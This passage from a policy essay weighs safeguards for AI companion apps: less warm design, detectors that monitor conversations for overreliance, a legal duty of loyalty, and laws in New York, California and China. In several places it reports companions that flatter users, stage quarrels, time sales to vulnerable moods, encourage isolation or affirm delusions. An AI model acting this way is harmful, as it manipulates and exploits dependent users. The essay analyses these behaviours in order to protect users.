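A less relationship-seeking companion doesn't claim feelings, say it missed the user or praise her for nothing. This safeguard covers more than a ban on particular tactics would, because it weakens the bond those tactics depend on. It constrains both the operator and the model. The best evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found that warmth made people more attached to their models without any lasting benefit, and that the colder models were also less sycophantic.

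The large differences that Singh and colleagues found between companies' models suggest that operators can make their companions less warm, but they may not want to. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, more people preferred the sycophantic chatbot than either alternative, so a company that made its companion less warm might lose users to one that didn't. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage.

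Such rules are coming for minors. New York bans outputs that suggest the companion is alive or has human emotions, imply a personal relationship, or flatter the user. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against much the same things, as well as against simulating romantic interest and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It doesn't forbid a kind reply to an upset child.

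Neither law specifies how to measure flattery. Adam's Law counts praise as excessive if it is "disproportionate to the context", which a court could read in many ways. Scores like those of Kirk and colleagues or Singh and colleagues could give regulators a firmer standard. California will also require independent audits by 2029, but until 2032 these apply only to operators with at least $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold covers the makers of the big general-purpose chatbots and probably exempts most companies that sell only companions.

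*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* sets the broader aim of judging a system by how it affects the user's psychological needs over time, including autonomy and ties to other people. A rule against the words "I missed you" is a crude version of this, but it can be enforced, and nobody yet knows how to write the broader aim into a statute.

### Monitoring across conversations

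Most safety filters check one message or reply at a time. That works for a request for bomb instructions, where the harm is in a single message, but not for harm that builds up over many messages. If a companion once tells the woman who lost her job that her husband may not understand, the remark is probably harmless and may be true. But if it says so every night for two months and she still hasn't told him, the remarks may have helped to isolate her, even though each would pass a filter. The filters that missed every invented romance-baiting conversation failed for the same reason.

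Nguyen and colleagues tested whether software could detect signs of overreliance. They gave three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, one user message at a time, with up to five messages before and after it, and asked whether that message showed a particular behaviour. At least one configuration performed satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours. Performance was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases a configuration finds with the share of its flagged messages that are real cases. A satisfactory configuration scored at least 0.70 for detecting the behaviour, and at least 0.80 when that score was averaged with its score for identifying messages without the behaviour.

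The detectors did especially well at spotting users who let the companion settle emotional questions (0.93) or treated it as uniquely able to meet their needs (0.96). They missed all five instances of users saying they had no need to talk to others, and the only instance of a user returning compulsively. These were the two rarest behaviours. Missing compulsive use matters because it is part of how Nguyen and colleagues define overreliance, but a record of when someone opens the app would probably reveal it better than their messages.

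In real use, a much larger share of alarms would also be false than in the test. Nguyen and colleagues gave the detectors one positive example for every four negative ones. In the full set of conversations, users deferred to the companion on an emotional question in only 87 of 12,726 messages, or about one in 146. A detector that found 93% of the positive examples in the test, and was right in 93% of its alarms, would have wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the negative examples. At those rates, it would find 81 of the 87 cases in the full set and raise about 220 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ordinary messages might cause fewer errors, because half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately hard.

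Even a perfect detector of this kind would find only single signs. To catch slow harm, an operator would have to track these signs over weeks and decide which patterns are worrying. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring combinations rather than to one message, but their data can't show which combinations lead to harm. Their detectors also analyze the user's messages. A monitor for exploitation should check the companion's messages too, since a companion can keep trying to sell things to a user whose own messages are sensible.

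An operator's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues suggest starting with mild friction. If a user keeps asking what to do, the companion could ask what she thinks before answering, or offer several possibilities. If she stops mentioning other people, it could suggest someone else to talk to. They want stronger evidence for more intrusive steps, and would not let software alone decide to cut someone off or contact a third party.

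Advice to seek human help is a mild form of friction and is usually sound, but it can hurt users by reminding them that they have no such help. One user's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist instead of coping alone. She answered that she couldn't afford one and that she was beginning to hate herself.

Monitoring seriously intrudes on privacy because the operator has to analyse a user's most intimate conversations over a long period. A dishonest operator could also use a record of who is becoming dependent to raise prices for the customers who would find it hardest to leave. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want operators to keep little data, give users control and not reuse the signals to increase engagement. They ran their own detectors on local machines, without sending the conversations to an outside company. An operator might be able to encrypt conversations and still offer some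 protection by running a small detector on the user's phone.

No American law covered here requires monitoring for overreliance. New York and California require operators to look for signs of suicide, and SB 243 requires them to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods. Adam's Law adds duties when a child is in imminent danger. Lecher reports that the operator must then alert parents, but the text of the law in GovBuddy lets it either tell a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. China comes closer to requiring monitoring for overreliance, since its December 2025 draft rules called for companies to assess how dependent their users were and to intervene in cases of addiction. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) gives emotional dependence as one of the reasons for China's rules.

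### A duty of loyalty

A lawyer may not use a client's secrets against that client. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies that collect people's personal data should owe them similar duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later proposed a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them.

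For companions, such a duty would nearly turn Baier's test into law. A loan offer timed for a user's bad evening would breach it, as would a quarrel staged to use up free messages. Unlike a list of banned features, it would also cover tactics nobody has thought of yet. Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot was not loyal to its shoppers even when its sponsored books were labeled.

There is no direct evidence on whether a legal duty to act in the user's interest would work for AI companions. The closest evidence comes from financial advice. "Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice", by Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi, compared American states with different rules and found that such a duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns on annuities by about 0.25 percentage points a year. That suggests these duties can change what sellers recommend. But an annuity's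 return is much easier to measure than the value of a companion's advice about a marriage.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious objection to Balkin's proposal in 2019. A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests constantly conflict with those of users if the company depends on targeted advertising. A duty of loyalty to users might then be too weak to matter, or strong enough to end the business model, which may be acceptable for companions. The duty would prevent operators from selling access to information about lonely users' moods, but an operator that charges a clear monthly fee could satisfy it fairly easily.

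Courts would also have to decide what is in a user's interest, and they are badly placed to judge whether a widower should talk to a chatbot every night. A narrow duty would avoid most of that difficulty, because courts would only have to decide whether the operator used his trust for its own gain and at his expense. But it would not cover accidental harm from training, such as a model that agrees with a user's delusion, because the operator did not use the user's trust for gain. That kind of harm calls for a duty of care, under which the operator would have to test for such failures and fix them.

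Neither state law in California or New York nor the EU's AI Act imposes a general duty of loyalty on companion operators. Adam's Law comes closest, by limiting the use of children's data.

### Treating adults like children

Adults may spend their money and affection on things other people find foolish. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a pattern "overreliance" means judging how people ought to seek support, and that this judgment most burdens people with few alternatives. A housebound person, for example, may have thought hard about her AI companion and decided that it improves her life.

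This is a strong argument against banning warm companions for adults, but it gives little reason to allow manipulation. A rule against staged quarrels would remove only the quarrels, and the law could make an exception for users who ask for them. But laws for children can also restrict adults. An adult New Yorker who refuses an age check will get a companion that isn't allowed to flatter her or remember what she confided yesterday.

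Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have barred children from using companions that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He objected that restrictions that broad might amount to a total ban for minors. He had a point, since no operator can show that a language model is incapable of saying something harmful. Adam's Law mostly requires "reasonable measures" instead, which an operator can take.

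### When protection itself hurts

People who have grown attached to a companion can suffer when it changes, and even a safety improvement could feel like a loss to them. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which some users of Soulmate, a companion app, reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after it shut down. One person in their own collection complained that her companion had stopped sending her poems and flowers.

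The new laws may also cause such losses. On 1 January, a companion that has spent a year calling itself the girlfriend of a 16-year-old in New York will have to stop. In July, companions may lose most of the information they have stored about young Californians. Neither law requires operators to warn users, phase in the change or let them keep their old conversations. Adding these duties would cost little. A gradual change would make sense for a companion that is merely too affectionate, but if a model is encouraging people to stop their medication, the operator should withdraw it at once and offer its users human help.

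A restriction could also remove support that someone needs. Some of the students in Maples and colleagues' survey credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The British trial found no lasting benefit from warmth, but it compared warm models with cold ones, so it doesn't show what would happen to a desperate person who had no AI companion.

Adam's Law limits minors' chatbot use by default to an hour at a stretch and two hours a day, with no stated exception for a crisis. Only a parent with a linked account can change the limits, which doesn't help a teenager whose parents are the problem. The limits apply to each operator separately, so the teenager could keep talking to another company's chatbot, perhaps a worse one. Operators could reduce these risks by keeping a short, plain form of support available after the limit, if regulators allowed it.

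### Where the gaps are

The safeguards are weakest against outside attackers. Scammers ignore notices, and a filter that reads single messages will not catch them. China's pre-launch assessments might deter someone from publishing a hostile companion, and stricter data limits would leave thieves less to steal. Other protection has to come from outside companion law, through secure accounts, checks by banks and app stores, and police who call victims before they send more money.

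The other gap is in protection for adults, because the strongest American laws on design, retention and data apply only to minors. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has tested most of these safeguards on people in an established relationship with an AI companion.

| Safeguard | Against the operator | Against outside attackers | Against the model's own habits | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
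| AI reminders | Weak, since most users know | None, since scammers won't comply | Weak | New York for all users; California and the EU where users could be mistaken |
| Sponsorship labels | Weak | None | None | California for minors, from July 2027 |
| Easy exit and retention bans | Good against pleading, doubtful against hooks | None | Some | California and New York for minors; the EU if significant harm is likely |
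| Limits on ads and confidences | Good | Some, since there is less to steal | Weak | California and New York for minors; EU data protection law for everyone |
| Age checks | Only decide who gets other protections | None | Only decide who gets other protections | California and New York |
| Less relationship-seeking design | Good | None | Good | California and New York for minors |
| Monitoring across conversations | Weak if the operator runs it | Possible but untested | Promising but untested | Suicide risk only, in California and New York |
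| Duty of loyalty | Potentially the broadest | Some, if it includes data security | Weak without a duty of care | None in California, New York or the EU's AI Act |
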